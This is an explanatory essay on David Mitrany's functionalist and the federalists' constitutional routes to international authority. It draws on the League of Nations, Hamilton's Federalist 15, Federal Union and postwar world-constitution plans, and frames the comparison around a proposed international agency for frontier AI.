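# Functionalist and Federalist Routes to Global Authority, and the Case for a Narrow AI Agency

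## What are the functionalist and federalist routes to global authority?

Functionalism and federalism are two theories of how states with no common government might come to share one, or at least share some of the work of governing. Functionalism is the theory of David Mitrany (1888–1975), a Romanian-born political scientist. He wanted governments to build international authority task by task, with each agency designed around the need it serves. Federalism is the view that lasting peace needs a constitution giving a common government defined powers over its members. Both ideas predate the Second World War, and around 1940 their supporters in Britain were arguing over the recent failure of the League of Nations.

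### What the League could not do

The victors of the First World War set up the League of Nations in 1920 to keep the peace. In Article 10 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. In Article 12 they agreed to take any serious dispute to arbitrators, to a court or to the League's Council, a small body on which the great powers had permanent seats, and in no case to go to war until three months after the ruling or report. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these promises counted as having attacked all the others, who promised to cut off trade and finance with it immediately.

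The League of Nations had much less power than its promises required. If a member was attacked, the Council could "advise upon the means" of resisting, and if this called for armed force, it could "recommend" what each government should send. It had no troops or taxes of its own, and most decisions needed the agreement of every member at the meeting. However, two-thirds of the Assembly, where all members sat, could admit a new member, and a bare majority of the Council could publish a report on a dispute. A majority report bound nobody, but a unanimous one, not counting the votes of the parties to the dispute, obliged members not to make war on a party that complied with it. Without unanimity, members kept the right to take whatever action they thought "necessary for the maintenance of right and justice", which could include war.

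Italy tested the arrangement on 3 October 1935, when its troops crossed from Eritrea into Ethiopia, a fellow member. Eight days later the League ruled that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The vote was fifty to one, with three abstentions, according to *League of Nations Sanctions*, part of a series on Ethiopian history. The League then imposed economic sanctions but left out oil. *History of the League of Nations*, by the United Nations library in Geneva, holds that an oil embargo would have halted the campaign. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936, and the League withdrew the sanctions on 15 July, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. Ethiopia lost its independence even though nearly all the members had agreed that Italy was in the wrong. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the members could not agree on any sanctions.

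The League did have successes. When Greek forces entered Bulgaria in 1925, the Council met quickly and the Greeks withdrew. The League's technical work, which its founders had regarded as secondary, went better still. UNOG Library describes conferences and expert committees on health, transport, communications and economic affairs, and more than a hundred conventions that member states ratified. A reader in 1940 could conclude from the League's record both that an organisation without power cannot stop a great power and that governments which would not fight for each other would still cooperate on quarantine and railways.

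### Two remedies for the same failure

The journalist Henry Brailsford drew the first lesson. He belonged to Federal Union, a British organisation that campaigned for a federation of free peoples. Brailsford (1940), in *The Federal Idea*, thought it too easy to blame the League's collapse on the weakness of particular statesmen. Its members had promised to treat a threat to one as a threat to all, and had then gone on arming and trading exactly as before, each for its own advantage. Britain, he pointed out, never built a battleship for the League's service or scrapped one because it trusted the League. Since a sovereign state will not bow to a majority, the League could act only when everyone agreed, "which meant that it could rarely act at all". (That is a little too strong, given the exceptions in the Covenant, though none of them touched the use of force.)

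His remedy was to transfer the right to make war, along with the weapons, to a federation. It would have a monopoly on air power, sea power and offensive arms, pay for them through some form of federal tax, and conduct foreign relations for all its members. On this federalist route, states begin by agreeing on a constitution that lists the powers passing to a common government and leaves the rest with the members. Within those powers, the government can make laws by majority vote and enforce them, even on members that voted against them. In a 1982 definition quoted in an essay on the website E-IR, the political theorist Preston King described a federation as a sovereign state like any other, except that its central government brings regional units into its decisions "on some constitutionally entrenched basis".

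Mitrany explained the League's failure much as Brailsford did, and the two had met at the *Manchester Guardian*. According to Rosenboim's study of his 1940s thought, *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013), Mitrany held that any order resting on legal pacts would fail because states care less about enforcing the pacts than about their immediate interests. He disagreed with the federalists about what to do next, because he thought a federation would reproduce the defects of the state on a larger scale and would have to come into being all at once.

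On the functionalist route, governments create an agency to meet a specific need that none of them can meet alone, such as transport or currency exchange. The agency's authority comes from that function and extends no further. Governments create separate agencies for other needs, and the members may differ. The states continue to exist, although Mitrany hoped that a dense enough web of such agencies would in time "make frontiers meaningless".

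Functionalists and federalists agreed on more than one might expect from their quarrel. The federalist Brailsford argued, as a functionalist might, that associations such as trade unions and choirs survive because they benefit their members, and that nobody had felt any loss on leaving the League. But he claimed that benefits on the scale Europe needed would require laws made by majority vote, because otherwise selfish interests would block them. The functionalist Mitrany thought that agencies could deliver many of the benefits without waiting for a legislature.

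The history of the League of Nations also poses a problem for the federalists. *The Failure of the League of Nations*, a chapter published online in 2010, claims that the League was bound to fail as constructed, and was also "bound to be constructed as it was constructed". If so, no better design was possible in 1919, and anyone proposing one in 1940 had to explain what had changed. The federalists' answer was the war itself. Brailsford noted that the Allies had pooled shipping, raw materials and military command in the First World War, and were reviving most of these arrangements in the Second. It was uncertain whether governments would keep them up once the danger had passed.

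### One river, two designs

Suppose three countries share a river. Barges use its whole length, the country furthest downstream floods every spring, and the country furthest upstream wants to build a dam.

A functionalist would give the three countries a joint commission, to which each government appoints engineers. The commission dredges the channel, sets the rules for locks and lights, runs the flood gauges and charges barges a toll to cover its costs. It has no authority over tariffs, schools or armies. A fourth country with many barges but no riverbank could join. The states along the Rhine have had a navigation commission since the nineteenth century. If the three countries later want electricity from the dam, they can widen the commission's job or set up a second body for power.

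A federalist would start with a constitution and a legislature that the peoples of all three countries elect. The legislature passes a river act by majority vote and funds the flood walls with a tax on everyone. A farmer in the country furthest downstream whose fields flood after a careless release of water can sue in a federal court. If the farmer wins, federal officers can enforce the judgment against the dam's managers, even if their own government objects. The legislature can later pass laws on harbours, customs or defence if the constitution lists them among its powers.

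The two designs produce different results in a dry year, when the country furthest upstream shuts its sluices to save its own harvest. The commission can measure the flow, publish the figures and propose a bargain, and it might threaten to stop dredging. The upstream government will give way only if it values the commission's services and its neighbours' goodwill more than the water. In the federation, a court orders the sluices open, and the upstream country has already accepted that it could lose such a case.

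That advantage also makes the federation harder to create. When its neighbours asked it to sign the constitution, the upstream country could already foresee the dry year, so it had good reason to refuse. It has much less reason to refuse a commission that only dredges.

According to Rosenboim, Mitrany became an expert on the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the United States created in the 1930s to develop a river basin crossing several states, and considered it an inspiring success. It is mixed evidence for functionalism. The agency's boundaries followed its task rather than state lines, as he recommended, but it was created by Congress, a federal legislature that already had the power to do so.

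### Authority, power and some related terms

*Authority* is a recognised right to decide, while *power* is the ability to compel. A football referee has authority over players who could easily knock him down, and a robber with a gun has power but no authority. The League's ruling against Italy carried some authority because fifty governments treated the question as the League's to settle, but the League had very little power to enforce it. Likewise, when barge captains follow a river commission engineer's buoys, they accept that marking the channel is her job, but she cannot stop a captain who ignores her.

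*Legitimacy* is the standing that makes a body's decisions worth obeying, or that leads people to believe they are. Philosophers usually mean the first (normative legitimacy) and social scientists the second (sociological legitimacy). A body can have either without the other, as when a fair river commission is widely hated. Legitimacy is a particular problem for functionalists. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, notes that Mitrany made no provision for democracy in his agencies because he assumed that technical facts would settle their policies and nobody would contest the result. Several critics call this antidemocratic and naive. Theiler replies that Mitrany added the assumption himself, and that the underlying functionalist logic can be kept without it.

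*Sovereignty* is supreme authority within a territory, with no superior outside it. Brailsford defined a sovereign state more bluntly as one that commands its own armed forces and makes peace or war as it chooses. For him, federation meant that states handed over their sovereignty, or the part of it that matters for peace. Mitrany preferred to bypass the question of sovereignty. In Rosenboim's interpretation, Mitrany's states would remain sovereign and powerful within their territories, while an international network of economic and social institutions took on some of their functions.

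A *specialised agency*, in United Nations usage, is an organisation with its own treaty, members and budget that works in one field and has a formal agreement with the UN. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets technical rules for air travel, is one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, is often listed with the specialised agencies but is not one, because it has a different legal relationship with the UN. Both are *narrow agencies*, meaning international bodies with one defined task. A *supranational* body can make decisions that bind a member state without that state's consent to each one. The European Union is supranational in many fields, including competition and external trade, but most specialised agencies are not supranational.

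### Scope and depth

International bodies differ in *scope*, the range of subjects they may deal with, and in *depth*, how strongly they may act on a subject. Depth runs from giving advice, through setting rules and inspecting, to issuing orders and punishing those who disobey. The four bodies below show that a body can have strong powers over a narrow range of subjects, though discussions of "world government" often assume that strong powers must cover everything. Two of the four exist. The United States proposed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946, but it was never created, and the federal world state has never been more than a plan.

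| Body | Scope | Depth | What it does, or would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Postal Union | Narrow | Shallow | Sets common rules for exchanging mail between countries, and leaves national postal services to carry them out |
| Atomic Development Authority (1946 proposal) | Narrow | Deep | Would have owned or managed dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and licensed and inspected the rest |
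| UN General Assembly | Broad | Shallow | Debates almost any international question, and makes recommendations to governments |
| Federal world state | Broad | Deep | Would legislate, tax, judge and police across many subjects |

The League of Nations belongs in the same category as the UN General Assembly. Under the Covenant, its Assembly could consider any matter within the League's work or affecting world peace, but on the most important matters its Council could only advise.

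Functionalists want each agency to be narrow, and federalists often want a narrow body too. Brailsford thought federating Europe would be "an incomparably harder task" than federating the thirteen American states had been, and he was ready to begin with a loose organisation and a short list of common concerns. Under his plan, the British and French parliaments would go on making their own domestic law. After the war, a minimalist wing of the world federalist movement wanted a world government whose only job was to prevent war. In the table, such a government would sit next to the Atomic Development Authority.

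The two schools mainly disagree about where power comes from and in what order to build it. Federalists think states or peoples grant power by agreeing to a constitution, which gives the common government its full powers from the first day, and the benefits come afterwards. Functionalists think an agency gains power as shippers, postal services and ministries start to rely on it, which makes its decisions hard to ignore. In their view, any constitution written later records authority that already exists.

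Federalists have to persuade governments to give up a great deal before receiving anything. Functionalists ask for little at the start, so they have to show that a shallow body can become a deep one, or that enough shallow bodies together can do the same work.

The Atomic Development Authority fits neither pattern neatly. It would have had a single task, as Mitrany recommended, but a treaty would have given it nearly all its powers at the outset, with no common legislature above it. Its sponsors believed that a danger like the atomic bomb left no time for authority to grow through use.

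Governments face the same choice again because in September 2026 more than 20 leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

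## How did Mitrany expect technical cooperation to grow into authority?

David Mitrany worked out how an agency could gain authority as people came to rely on it in four main texts over some forty years. *The Progress of International Government* (1933), based on his lectures at Yale, outlines the argument, and the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* (1943) sets it out in full. He defended it in an article, *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), and looked back on it in *The Functional Theory of Politics* (1975), published shortly before his death.

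### Where the theory came from

Mitrany grew up Jewish in Romania, which conscripted Jews but barred them from politics, from owning land and from becoming officers (Ashworth 2006, *David Mitrany and South-East Europe*). He left in 1908, and in 1912 he enrolled at the London School of Economics, where the liberal thinker L. T. Hobhouse gave him the idea of organising society by function. Before he became an internationalist, he published a pamphlet in 1917 pressing Romania's claims to Transylvania, Bessarabia and Bukovina, and a year later he was one of four experts who persuaded the British government to favour breaking up the Habsburg Empire.

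Mitrany drew much of his evidence from the First World War. For the Carnegie Endowment's history of the war, he studied how governments in south-eastern Europe ran their wartime economies. Ashworth calls the resulting book, published in 1936, Mitrany's first thorough examination of functional government in practice. *Experiments in international administration* (2015) traces the influence on Mitrany of James Arthur Salter, a British civil servant who wanted experts attached to national ministries to settle technical matters together, away from politics. During the war, Salter worked for the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which shared out scarce ships among Britain, France, Italy and the United States. The council could not order a country's ships to sail. It got results largely because the officials who agreed on a plan were often responsible for carrying it out at home.

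When the Second World War began, Mitrany joined a Foreign Office research group. The *Bibliography* of his writings, on a University of Bucharest website, traces *A Working Peace System* to a paper he wrote for the group in January 1941. In the paper's title, he asked whether international organisation should be territorial, ideological or functional. In 1943 he also became political adviser to the Anglo-Dutch company Unilever. Rosenboim argues that he took the job because he believed businesses already cooperated across borders in ways that governments could copy, and that public bodies reformed in this way would then regulate business.

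### From a need to an agency

Mitrany had a theory, and it follows a fairly definite order, though he disclaimed it. "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety," he wrote in 1948, complaining that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

Technical cooperation starts with a need that people already feel. The three countries on the river in the previous section want barges to get through, and they can agree on that without agreeing on who owns a disputed village on the left bank. Their governments then set up an agency fitted to that job. Mitrany wanted to bind interests together "where they are common, and to the extent to which they are common". If the three countries united for all purposes, they would have to share matters in which they have no common interest, and they would shut out a fourth country that owns half the barges.

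Mitrany thought people then had to see the agency working, because the public could not keep supporting an abstraction. Goodwill towards international organisation was already plentiful in 1948, and he wanted to feed it "a diet of hard facts and practicable measures". Working lights on a river and cheaper coal at the quayside would be enough.

Cooperation then becomes a habit. The engineers learn one another's methods, the ministries stop drawing their own charts, and captains plan their year around the commission's dredging schedule. Each country now relies on the others for part of its affairs, though none of them decided to trust its neighbours.

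Mitrany's account of sovereignty rests on these habits. When governments give an agency a task and the means to do it, he wrote in *A Working Peace System*, "a slice of sovereignty is transferred from the old authority to the new". He expected enough of these transfers to move the real seat of authority in time. The members pool as much of their power as the task needs and share in directing the whole, without any state formally surrendering its sovereignty. The upstream country is legally as sovereign as before and may leave, but it would then have to buy dredgers and train pilots, and it might find that nobody left in the ministry knew how to take soundings.

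When an agency succeeds, people also notice new needs. More barges crowd the harbours, and someone reading the flood gauges thinks of building a dam. Mitrany expected agencies to multiply in this way, and to need coordinating only once several of them interfered with one another.

The step from habits of cooperation to the transfer of sovereignty is the weakest in Mitrany's sequence, as the quarrel over water in a dry year suggests. The slices of sovereignty he described were all ones that governments were willing to hand over, and he never showed what would make them give up one they badly wanted to keep.

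### Technical self-determination

Mitrany used the term "technical self-determination" for the idea that the nature of a task determines an agency's size, organs and powers, so governments would not have to bargain over them as constitutional questions. He suggested organising railways by continent, shipping across continents, and aviation and broadcasting universally. If the engineers found in practice that they lacked a power, governments could add it. He hoped this approach would also ease quarrels about voting, since a small state that would never accept a lesser vote in a world parliament might let the countries with the most ships lead a shipping board.

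For some tasks this is close to the truth. Radio signals cross borders, so neighbouring countries have to agree on frequencies or put up with interference from each other. An engineer can use physics to work out roughly which countries need to be part of the agreement, but not who should pay or who gets the best frequencies.

In the 1950s, governments agreed that poor countries needed capital but disagreed over who should control the money. A technical study of the need could not have resolved that dispute. Poorer countries wanted a United Nations fund that would make grants, in an organisation where each state had one vote. The United States and other rich countries preferred the World Bank, where votes depend mainly on how much capital a member has subscribed. After years of dispute, governments created a modest UN Special Fund, which began work in 1959, and then in 1960 a new arm of the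 World Bank for cheap loans. James Sewell covered this history in *Functionalism and World Politics* (1966).

The boundaries of a functional body depend on whose needs count. Mitrany's examples included the cartels through which British shipping, cotton and steel firms had reorganised their industries. The firms built these bodies to meet a need they shared, but their customers might have drawn the boundaries differently.

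Theiler claims in *International functionalism and democracy* that one can remove technical self-determination and keep the rest of the theory. If so, an agency could still gain authority through use while its members argued openly about its policies. It would need some way to settle those arguments, such as votes or a court, and would have to borrow something from the federalists to do so.

### Coordination without a government

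Mitrany thought of coordination as a series of levels, and governments needed to go only as far up as their problems required. Agencies doing similar work would coordinate first, as when rail, road and river authorities match their timetables and freight connections. Groups of agencies in different fields, such as shipping and raw materials, might then have to work together. These groups might in turn deal with an international planning body, such as an investment board or a development commission, which could advise them or have some power to direct them.

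Mitrany noted that people habitually assume an overall political authority must oversee the functional agencies. He thought such an authority was out of reach in 1943 and, more unusually, not essential to the needs he wanted to meet. Governments could agree on each function separately and grant the money and powers for it. Agencies would need a common superior only if they conflicted constantly, and he saw no reason why a postal union and a health organisation would.

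Some agencies would make conflicting demands, however. If the shipping board and a housing agency both want the same steel, somebody has to choose between them, as a cabinet does inside a state. An advisory planning board can only recommend an answer, and one with the power to allocate steel among nations is already a good part of an economic government. Mitrany could point to the Allied boards, which divided up ships and materials in both wars without a common legislature, but their members were fighting the same enemy, which made compromise much easier.

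### The New Deal

Mitrany relied most on an example from inside one country, the United States. After 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt and Congress created a series of federal agencies to deal with bank failures, farm prices, unemployment and electric power. In *A Working Peace System* Mitrany stressed that Roosevelt and Congress had treated each problem as a practical matter in itself, without relating it to a general theory of government, and had let new functions grow out of old ones like dividing cells. Washington had become a national capital as never before, and states and cities had got used to it. "A great constitutional transformation has thus taken place without any changes in the Constitution," he wrote.

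Mitrany was right that power moved to Washington even though the text of the Constitution barely changed. Americans began to look to the federal government because it insured their savings and paid their pensions. But the change met more resistance than he acknowledged. The Supreme Court struck down Roosevelt's main industrial law in 1935 and his farm programme in 1936. It began to uphold such laws only in 1937, after Roosevelt had won re-election by a landslide and threatened to add judges. Roosevelt had an electorate behind him, a Congress that could tax, and opponents who accepted the courts, none of which an international agency has.

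Mitrany tried to apply the model to the region he knew best. The *Bibliography* lists a private note of 1943 on a Danubian road transport authority and a paper of 1944 on a regional authority for the Danube valley, which he revised under the title "A TVA for the Danube Valley", after the Tennessee Valley Authority. Neither authority was created. The Danube did get a new navigation commission in 1948, but its membership depended more on Soviet military power than on barge traffic. The Soviet Union and its allies, who had a majority at the founding conference in Belgrade, limited membership to states on the river, over the objections of Britain, France and the United States.

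### Four premises

For Mitrany's agencies to add up to peace, four separate claims have to hold:

1. Governments can deal with welfare needs apart from their political quarrels.
2. People come to value whoever serves them, even when it is not their own state.
3. Cooperation on one matter breeds cooperation on others.
4. A dense web of cooperation makes war less likely.

Someone can accept one of these without accepting the next. The American political scientist Inis Claude examined the reasoning in *Swords into Plowshares* (first published in 1956), a history and analysis of international organisation. He thought the agencies did valuable work but doubted that it would lead to what functionalists expected.

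### Can welfare stay out of politics?

Claude asked whether nations could bring a group of problems to an international workshop and "shed their conflicts at the door". He thought the trend ran the other way. Once governments had taken responsibility for jobs, prices and health, they could lose elections over these issues and were unlikely to leave them to foreign experts.

Mitrany had noticed the same trend and at first drew a hopeful conclusion from it. According to the preface of a Romanian edition of the pamphlet, *Un sistem de pace operativ* (2023), he argued in a wartime study that the new nationalism would have social aims, whereas nineteenth-century nationalism had cultural ones. A nation could teach its own language in schools without help from abroad, but it could not achieve prosperity alone, so it would be open to cooperation. By 1948 he was less confident. Countries were transforming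 their societies on a national basis, and he saw in this "an actual danger of regression".

A later dispute in the Universal Postal Union, which Mitrany took as a precedent for functional government, provides a test of his argument. In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the union, because it held that the fees post offices pay each other for delivering parcels let Chinese sellers post goods to American customers too cheaply. In September 2019 the members agreed to let it set its own rates, and it stayed. The episode supports Claude, because a trade dispute took over a seemingly technical question about parcels. It also gives Mitrany some support, because a powerful government that was free to leave chose to bargain for better terms instead.

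Mitrany advised beginning where interests already coincide and avoiding points of difference as far as possible. This answers part of Claude's objection, because Mitrany no longer has to claim that welfare is unpolitical by nature, only that some of it is uncontroversial enough to work on at any given moment. But agencies that follow this advice will cluster around easy subjects, so the theory depends more heavily on cooperation spreading from those subjects to the hard ones.

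### Do people value whoever serves them?

According to Ashworth, one benefit Mitrany expected of functional government was that it would win popular support by meeting needs and so weaken nationalism. But hardly anyone notices the service international agencies provide. Someone in Oslo who receives a letter from Lima will thank the Norwegian postal worker, if anyone. National administrations get the credit because the agencies mostly work through them.

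Hammarlund (2003), in *Liberal Internationalism and the Decline of the State*, gathers evidence that people's loyalties had not moved away from the state. People still looked to national governments in a recession and were still willing to die for their countries, and separatists around the world still wanted a state of their own. Taxes had risen as a share of output in rich countries over the preceding decade. One would not expect this if sixty years of functional agencies had been drawing those loyalties away.

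Other critics hold that functional bodies are too thin and fragmented for their members to feel any democratic commitment to them. Theiler rejects this in *International functionalism and democracy*. There is at least no reason why a commitment has to cover the whole of life to be real. Trade unionists, for example, can be committed to their union even though it covers only part of their lives.

A defender of Mitrany can also argue that the river commission doesn't need the affection of everyone in the valley, only shippers, pilots and ministry officials who would protest if their government walked out. This claim is more believable than the one about nationalism, but it is also weaker, because the people who would protest are few and may lose to a government that has the general public behind it. Surveys can test whether the wider public trusts such agencies at all.

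### Does one agency lead to another?

Mitrany's idea can mean two things here. One is that needs are connected, so that a deeper channel leads to bigger harbours and then to common customs forms. This often happens. The other is that habits of cooperation spread, so that governments used to cooperating over mail become readier to cooperate over armaments. Claude doubted this second effect, and the early record supports him. European governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 and the postal union in 1874, but they still went to war with one another in 1914.

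Mitrany might have answered that he relied on connected needs. In his account of the New Deal, each function led to others because the work required it, and nobody had to learn a cooperative outlook. But connected needs tend to lead from one economic subject to another, and rarely from something like postal service to military affairs. He also said little about who would push a reluctant government from one task to the next, a role Ernst Haas later gave to interest groups and ambitious officials.

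### Would the web prevent war?

Mitrany had two easily confused arguments that technical cooperation would grow into authority. One concerns motive: he thought people whose needs are met have less reason to fight. According to *World development and world government* (2015), the introduction to a collection of journal articles that includes his, it was customary in the mid-twentieth century to believe that political problems would be solved once economic ones were. Claude doubted that history supported this view. Germany was among the richest and best-administered countries in the world when it went to war in 1914 and 1939, and the world's poorest peoples had started neither war.

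Mitrany's other argument concerns the means to wage war, and it holds up better. Ashworth explains that Mitrany wanted to take the management of important functions out of governments' hands partly to make it harder for them to mobilise their economies for total war. In *A Working Peace System* Mitrany added that technical agencies could watch for strategic railways and suspicious stocks of metal or grain, and could even withhold their services from a state that threatened its neighbours. A country that depended on an international board for its shipping would have to think hard before attacking another member.

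Cutting a member off from supplies would be a serious restraint, but only an agency with extensive powers could do it. The agency would need inspectors with access to stockpiles and the right to cut off members, and its other members would have to bear the resulting losses. The League's members had the legal means to deny Italy oil in 1935 and did not use them. Counting on functional agencies in such a crisis assumes that they already have the authority whose growth needs explaining.

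Defenders can fairly say that the international unions of 1914 did not test Mitrany's theory, since they carried letters and telegrams and controlled no coal, steel or ships. This reply would be stronger if Mitrany had indicated how extensive cooperation must be before it can prevent war. Claude raised the related worry that functional cooperation works slowly, if at all, and that a war may destroy it before it succeeds.

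### Why Morgenthau backed the approach

Hans Morgenthau, the best-known American realist, was an unlikely ally for Mitrany. Realists see international politics as a struggle for power among states, and Morgenthau had observed in his textbook *Politics Among Nations* that conflicts between great powers overshadow whatever functional agencies do for people's well-being. Yet when Kurt Dreifuss, an advocate of a "world service federation," contacted him in 1965, Morgenthau told him to read *A Working Peace System*. Dreifuss could not find a copy, so Morgenthau lent him his own worn one. Dreifuss then arranged a new edition, published in 1966 with an introduction by Morgenthau.

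Nuclear weapons had changed what Morgenthau expected of the state. He argued that a state's basic job is to protect its citizens' lives and way of life, and that no state could any longer do this against a nuclear attack. He had long held that a world state would be the remedy but was unattainable, because no world community existed to support one. Functional agencies offered a way to build that community out of shared interests, and he concluded that the future of civilisation was tied to their success.

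Morgenthau came round to Mitrany's approach, but he argued from necessity. If nothing else can save civilisation, it is sensible to try functional agencies even at poor odds, but that does not make them more likely to succeed. Morgenthau had no new evidence that loyalties were shifting, and he did not withdraw his point about great-power conflict. He seems to have thought that the agencies would have to grow despite that conflict.

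### What Mitrany did not claim

Mitrany gave no timetable. Ashworth notes that Mitrany counted it an advantage that functional government could develop slowly, as people became ready to hand over each function. Rosenboim observes that the 1943 pamphlet offers few practical details, partly deliberately, because Mitrany thought the details should come from the work.

Mitrany expected a network of bodies with different members and powers, and he did not aim at a world state. He allowed that one might regard functional arrangements as elements of a "federalism by instalments", and he published an article called "Functional Federalism" in 1950. So he left open the possibility that the agencies might one day resemble a government, but he denied that anyone had to plan or wait for this.

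His readers have had trouble telling how much of this was prediction. Hammarlund concludes that Mitrany was mainly arguing for a smaller role for the state in economic and international life, and partly concealed that argument in claims about where history was heading. Ashworth is more sympathetic and thinks Mitrany's "cobweb" has to some extent come to pass, in the UN's specialised agencies, transnational companies and non-governmental organisations. The cobweb does exist, but the number of organisations in it measures how often governments find it useful to cooperate, which they can do for a century without giving up a decision they care about.

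Mitrany set no date for his forecast, so nobody can say that it has failed, but we can test his mechanism in particular agencies. If he was right, an agency that has done its job well for fifty years should hold powers that its founders withheld, and its members should sometimes obey it when they would rather not.

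## Why did federalists want a constitution first, and what became of their attempts?

Federalists thought that states would not obey an agency against their strong wishes, however long and well it had served them. They argued that a body dependent on its members' consent works only until a member's vital interests are at stake. In their view, a common government could avoid this only if it had its own laws, money and force. Because such powers are dangerous, federalists wanted the members to grant them openly, in a constitution that also set limits on those powers.

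### Why consent runs out

In 1781 the thirteen American states formed a confederation. Its Congress could decide how many soldiers and how much money it needed, but it had to ask the state governments to supply them. Alexander Hamilton, in *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union* (1787), traced most of the confederation's troubles to this arrangement. The essay is the fifteenth of the *Federalist Papers*, which he wrote with James Madison and John Jay to win support for a new constitution. He complained that Congress made laws for governments and not for people. In theory its resolutions bound the states, but in practice they were "mere recommendations which the States observe or disregard at their option".

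Hamilton described how the states gradually withdrew their support from Congress. At first they met its demands unequally. Those that had paid most then asked why they should carry more than their share when others paid less. Without any state having to break with the others, each gave less and less until Congress could barely keep up the forms of government.

He also argued that a law without a penalty is only advice. Courts can punish individuals, but a union that gives orders to states can enforce them only with an army. In such a union "every breach of the laws must involve a state of war". He concluded that the union's authority had to apply directly to individual citizens.

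Hamilton was campaigning, and he blamed the confederation's design for some misfortunes, such as falling land prices, that had other causes too. But he was right that the design left Congress short of money. Amending the confederation's rules required every state's consent, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal blocked an import duty that would have given Congress its own income.

Hamilton was too quick to conclude that only armed force can enforce a judgment against a state. The European Union's court can fine member governments, and they usually pay, even without a European army to make them. But the Union can also withhold the large sums it gives them, and national judges apply its law to people and companies, so it has part of what Hamilton asked for.

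Hamilton thought independent nations could sensibly make a treaty for a precise purpose if it settled every detail beforehand and left "nothing to future discretion", though he did not trust them to keep it under pressure. A treaty on the weight of letters fits this description well. Mitrany's agencies would soon stop fitting it, because he wanted their powers to change as the work required, and such agencies have to keep making choices that their members may resent.

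### Law, revenue and force

Three young Englishmen, Charles Kimber, Derek Rawnsley and Patrick Ransome, launched Federal Union in November 1938, a few weeks after Britain and France had let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Brailsford, writing for the organisation in 1940, added two steps to Hamilton's argument. He argued that sovereign states will not accept being outvoted, so a common legislature has to represent people, and one must "break down frontiers and count heads".

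His other addition concerned the great powers. Britain had never relied on Geneva for its safety, because it had its own navy. Brailsford thought common defence would work only when the strong depended on it as much as the weak: "We shall then insist that it works, and not till then." On this view, a great power that gives up its own forces has a reason to keep the federation in good order. The argument is clever, but it describes how governments would behave after joining, and a great power has to take the risk of joining first.

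Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, gave the federalist case its most popular form in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), which Albert Einstein recommended to the public. Reves held that groups in contact with one another, whether tribes, cities or nations, fight as long as each is fully sovereign and stop once they all come under a higher law. The American Civil War is an awkward case for this rule, because the states had shared a constitution for more than seventy years, and more Americans died in that war than in any foreign war. Reves could reply that the South was trying to take its sovereignty back, but that would reduce his rule to the claim that a common government prevents war for as long as its members accept it.

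### Why the constitution had to come first

A government with its own taxes and army could oppress its members, so federalists relied on a constitution to restrain it. The Union of European Federalists' *Federalism in the History of Thought* lists the usual safeguards. The constitution is written and supreme, neither the central government nor the states can amend it alone, a supreme court settles disputes over its meaning, and each level of government has enough revenue of its own. If an agency instead gains powers gradually, citizens cannot point to when they agreed to them or to a text that sets their limits.

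Altiero Spinelli argued that the timing of a constitution was as important as its text. He was a former communist whom Mussolini's government had confined on the island of Ventotene. In 1941, after some of Federal Union's publications had reached the island, he wrote a manifesto there with the economist Ernesto Rossi. They expected the end of the war to leave Europe's states in ruins and its people ready for something new. If the old parties rebuilt national governments first, each state would soon have its own army, tariffs and civil servants again, and an interest in keeping them. They argued that federalists had to found a European federation before that happened, with a single army in place of the national ones.

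The manifesto fits badly with the idea of an openly granted constitution. Spinelli and Rossi wanted a revolutionary party to take charge during the crisis and build the new state, and expected true democracy to form around it afterwards. Few later federalists repeated this proposal, but it responded to a real problem, since people who do not yet form a political body cannot easily elect an assembly to found one.

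Others thought the federalists had the order wrong. A critic in The Spectator (1940) wrote that W. B. Curry, a Devon headmaster and one of Federal Union's best-known writers, would not succeed in uprooting national traditions "by drafting ideal constitutions". The critic also wanted something like a United States of Europe, but thought it would take patience.

### Two designs for a world government

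In 1945 a group of scholars at the University of Chicago set up a Committee to Frame a World Constitution. Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, chaired it, and the Italian-born writer G. A. Borgese did much of the drafting. In 1948 they published their *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, which proposed a state called the Federal Republic of the World.

Voters everywhere would elect a Federal Convention, with one delegate for each million people. With well over two thousand delegates, the Convention would meet only briefly every three years, mainly to elect a president for a single six-year term and a Council of 99 to make the laws. To stop the most populous countries from taking every seat, the committee divided the world into nine regions, among them India, Africa and a region called Atlantis built around the United States. Each region would have nine seats on the Council,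 and the Convention would fill the remaining eighteen from anywhere.

The committee split power because it worried about tyranny. The president and six other people, known as the Guardians, would control the armed forces. A Tribune of the People would defend individuals and minorities against the world government and against their own states. But the republic would still have very wide powers, including the power to tax, issue money, regulate trade and migration, and plan the development of natural resources. The draft also declared earth, water, air and energy to be the common property of mankind.

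Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law, took a more cautious approach in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They rewrote the United Nations Charter article by article, keeping the General Assembly but weighting its votes so that the four most populous countries would have thirty representatives each and the smallest countries one. A seventeen-member Executive Council with no veto would replace the Security Council.

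The Clark and Sohn plan centred on a timetable for disarmament. After a preparatory stage, every country would cut its forces by a tenth each year for ten years, under UN inspection, until it had only police. Over the same period the UN would build a standing force of between 200,000 and 600,000. Governments would collect taxes to pay for this, up to two per cent of world output. Like the Chicago committee and Hamilton, Clark and Sohn thought that individuals as well as governments should be bound by the law, and that individuals should answer for breaches in world courts.

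Holding individuals responsible solves Hamilton's problem less neatly at this scale. Suppose a general hides a few missiles and a world court orders his arrest. If his government wants the missiles hidden, its police will not arrest him, and the UN force would have to enter the country to do it. In a small country that might be a police operation, but in the Soviet Union it would have been a war. Clark and Sohn counted on disarmament to make such a refusal hopeless, which would help only after the ten years of disarmament were over.

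### How much should a world government do?

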